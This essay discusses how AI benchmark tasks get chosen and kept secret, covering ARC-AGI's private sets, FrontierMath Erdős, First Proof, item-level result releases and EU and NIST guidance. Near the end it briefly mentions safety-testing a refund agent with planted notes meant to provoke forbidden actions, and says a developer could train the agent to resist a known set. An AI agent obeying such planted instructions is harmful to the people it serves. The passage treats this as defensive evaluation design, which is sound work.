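The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of visual puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, keeps some puzzles more secret than others. Anyone can download the public puzzles. The foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, because it has to send those puzzles to the companies' servers and can't be certain that nobody there keeps them. It reserves the most secure set, which is fully private, for contests in which entrants' programs run offline on machines the organisers control, so the best-known commercial models aren't tested on it.

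When the foundation tested o3 in December 2024, the model scored 82.8% on the public puzzles and 75.7% on the semi-private ones at its cheaper setting. Familiarity with the public puzzles could explain the gap, but the semi-private set had only 100 puzzles, so chance or a small difference in difficulty could also explain it. For the second version of the benchmark, the foundation first tested the puzzles on people and matched the sets by difficulty, which makes such gaps easier to interpret.

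A private test set also becomes less secret with use, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Four contests used the same 100 private puzzles from the first version, and the organisers gave entrants roughly 10,000 scores on them. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout addresses this leakage.

Keeping a test's tasks secret stops developers from tuning a model to them. The people who chose the tasks may still have chosen badly, and secrecy makes their choice harder for others to judge.

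### Drawing tasks from somebody else's list

Drawing tasks at random can prevent anyone from choosing individual tasks. The tester finds a list that other people keep for their own purposes, such as all the faults reported to a bank's software team in 2026. She publishes a rule for which entries are eligible, freezes the list, and draws from it using a random number she can't control, such as one based on next Friday's lottery result. If she generated the number herself, she could keep drawing until she liked the tasks.

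Turning the entries into tasks takes the most work, and it can reintroduce selection. Suppose the tester draws 200 faults but can't build a working copy of the program for 60 of them. The model repairs 70% of the remaining 140. If the 60 abandoned faults involve old, tangled systems on which the model would succeed only 30% of the time, its success rate across all 200 would be 58%. The tester should publish how many entries she dropped and why, and perhaps have an engineer examine a few of them by hand.

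OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from an outside list, by total pay, but professionals then wrote the tasks. Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős also starts from an outside list, a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. The site has 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 that he considered both important and difficult.

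Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this choice "very personal and subjective". Seven of the problems, for instance, concern one of Bloom's favourite topics, so a single new idea might solve several at once. An earlier project avoided such judgments by running an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into the proof language Lean, and the agent resolved nine. But the volunteers' interests then determined which problems were tested, and many of the less famous problems turn out to be easy once somebody looks at them.

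AI companies had been announcing proofs without saying how many problems they had tried, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as "a numerator without a denominator". With a fixed list of 68 problems, that number is known. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Counting those would have raised its score from 3% to 7% (5 out of 68). Epoch published the extra solutions but kept them out of the score because they had cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. Readers can therefore see the model's score under the stated rules and also what it can solve with more spending.

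### Outside examiners and new problems

An independent evaluator can also write or choose the tasks, ideally after the developer has stated its claim and stopped changing the model. The developer then can't prepare for particular tasks or leave out those that its model fails. But it may still influence the evaluation through funding or access. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report.

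A critic of the developer would be harder to influence but has their own motive and, like the competitor in the example of the ten task families, could pick the tasks where the model does worst. A critic is therefore no better than a friendly examiner for testing a claim about a rate. But a critic is the better choice for testing a claim that a model never does something, because they will look hardest for a counterexample.

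Developers cannot memorise tasks that are newly written for each round. First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, tests AI systems on batches of ten research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. For its third batch, it ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, giving each 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts met the following week to grade the anonymised proofs. On 14 October, First Proof published everything, including the problems, the referees' reports and the costs. The best system solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven.

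The main drawback is the expert time needed to write new problems and grade every answer. This keeps the batches small, which makes progress hard to measure. OpenAI's entry solved seven problems, up from five in the previous batch, but each batch had ten different problems, so the increase could easily be luck. First Proof also began deducting marks for wrong answers, which might change how often a system attempts a problem. Retesting an older model on each new batch would help show whether scores rose because the models were better or because the problems were easier.

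The examiners still choose the problems in each batch. First Proof's problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can produce a hundred-page proof.

### Publishing every answer

All these remedies work better if readers can see the result on each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish every item with the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Evaluators already have this information after running a test, so the extra work is mostly checking it and converting it to a common format.

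Item-level results can show what a test really measures. The paper gives the example of 1,000 questions meant to test simple deduction. In one, the model has to say what Emily is afraid of, given that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups mostly corresponded to the animal in the correct answer. For example, questions whose answer was "wolf" formed one group, and those whose answer was "sheep" formed another. Some models evidently tended to name certain animals, which affected their deduction scores.

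Publishing tasks is risky because they end up in training data. The paper suggests delaying publication or giving access only to verified researchers. For tests that have a short life anyway, the best compromise seems to be First Proof's, which is to publish each batch after use. Doing the same with FrontierMath would use up problems that took a lot of work to write, though its error rate shows the drawback of keeping them private.

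Publication does not stop a developer from running an evaluation ten times and reporting only the best run. To prevent this, the evaluator needs a public record that lists every run as soon as it starts.

### What official texts ask for

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risks. Signatories agree to test these models rigorously and to try hard to bring out dangerous abilities. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find any evaluators after a proper search.

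The code doesn't list tasks, so developers and the evaluators they appoint choose them. Signatories must describe the tasks in their reports to the EU's AI Office and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but choosing them randomly prevents a developer from showing only its favourites, and the office can ask for more.

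In the United States, NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models in January 2026. It recommends that evaluators decide what they want to measure before they select a benchmark, and that they report how they ran the test. The advice is sensible but voluntary, and the evaluator still chooses the benchmark. The guidance does not require a random draw or a public commitment to particular tasks before testing.

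### Choosing earlier

Each of these remedies still leaves someone with choices to make. People choose the list that a random draw samples from, and they write the problems for a sealed test. Someone who preregisters a test still decides which benchmark to use, how much effort to put into elicitation and what counts as a pass.

Choosing task families in advance helps only to the extent that whoever chooses them can't predict the results. The model tested on ten task families passes 50% of tasks overall and 64% in its five best families. A developer that had to choose five families with no information would get 50% on average. But most developers have tested an earlier model. Suppose the two models' pass rates across the families have a correlation of 0.8. If the developer chose the five families where the old model did best, the new model's expected score would be about 61%. The developer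 would keep 11 of the 14 points it could have gained by choosing afterwards, even if it registered its choice a year in advance and followed the plan exactly.

A public commitment is still worth more than that calculation suggests. Anyone can see which five families are missing and test the model on them, or ask the developer why it left them out. If the commitment also covers later models, the developer can't change its selection when its models' strengths change. Rivals and customers can object before there is a score to defend, when it is easier to agree on a fair test. For a claim about a success rate, the best arrangement would be to draw tasks at random from a public sampling frame that the developer didn't choose, after the model is final, and to record every run.

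Safety claims need a different kind of commitment. If the maker of the refund agent announces the exact 20 planted notes it will test, it can train the agent to resist those 20. It should instead commit publicly to what counts as a forbidden action and let outsiders write whatever notes they like. How much effort to count also depends on the claim. Astra's three extra Erdős solutions each cost more than the $300 limit, so Epoch was right to leave them out of a score that describes what the model does for $300. The same solutions would have refuted a claim that the model cannot solve those problems.
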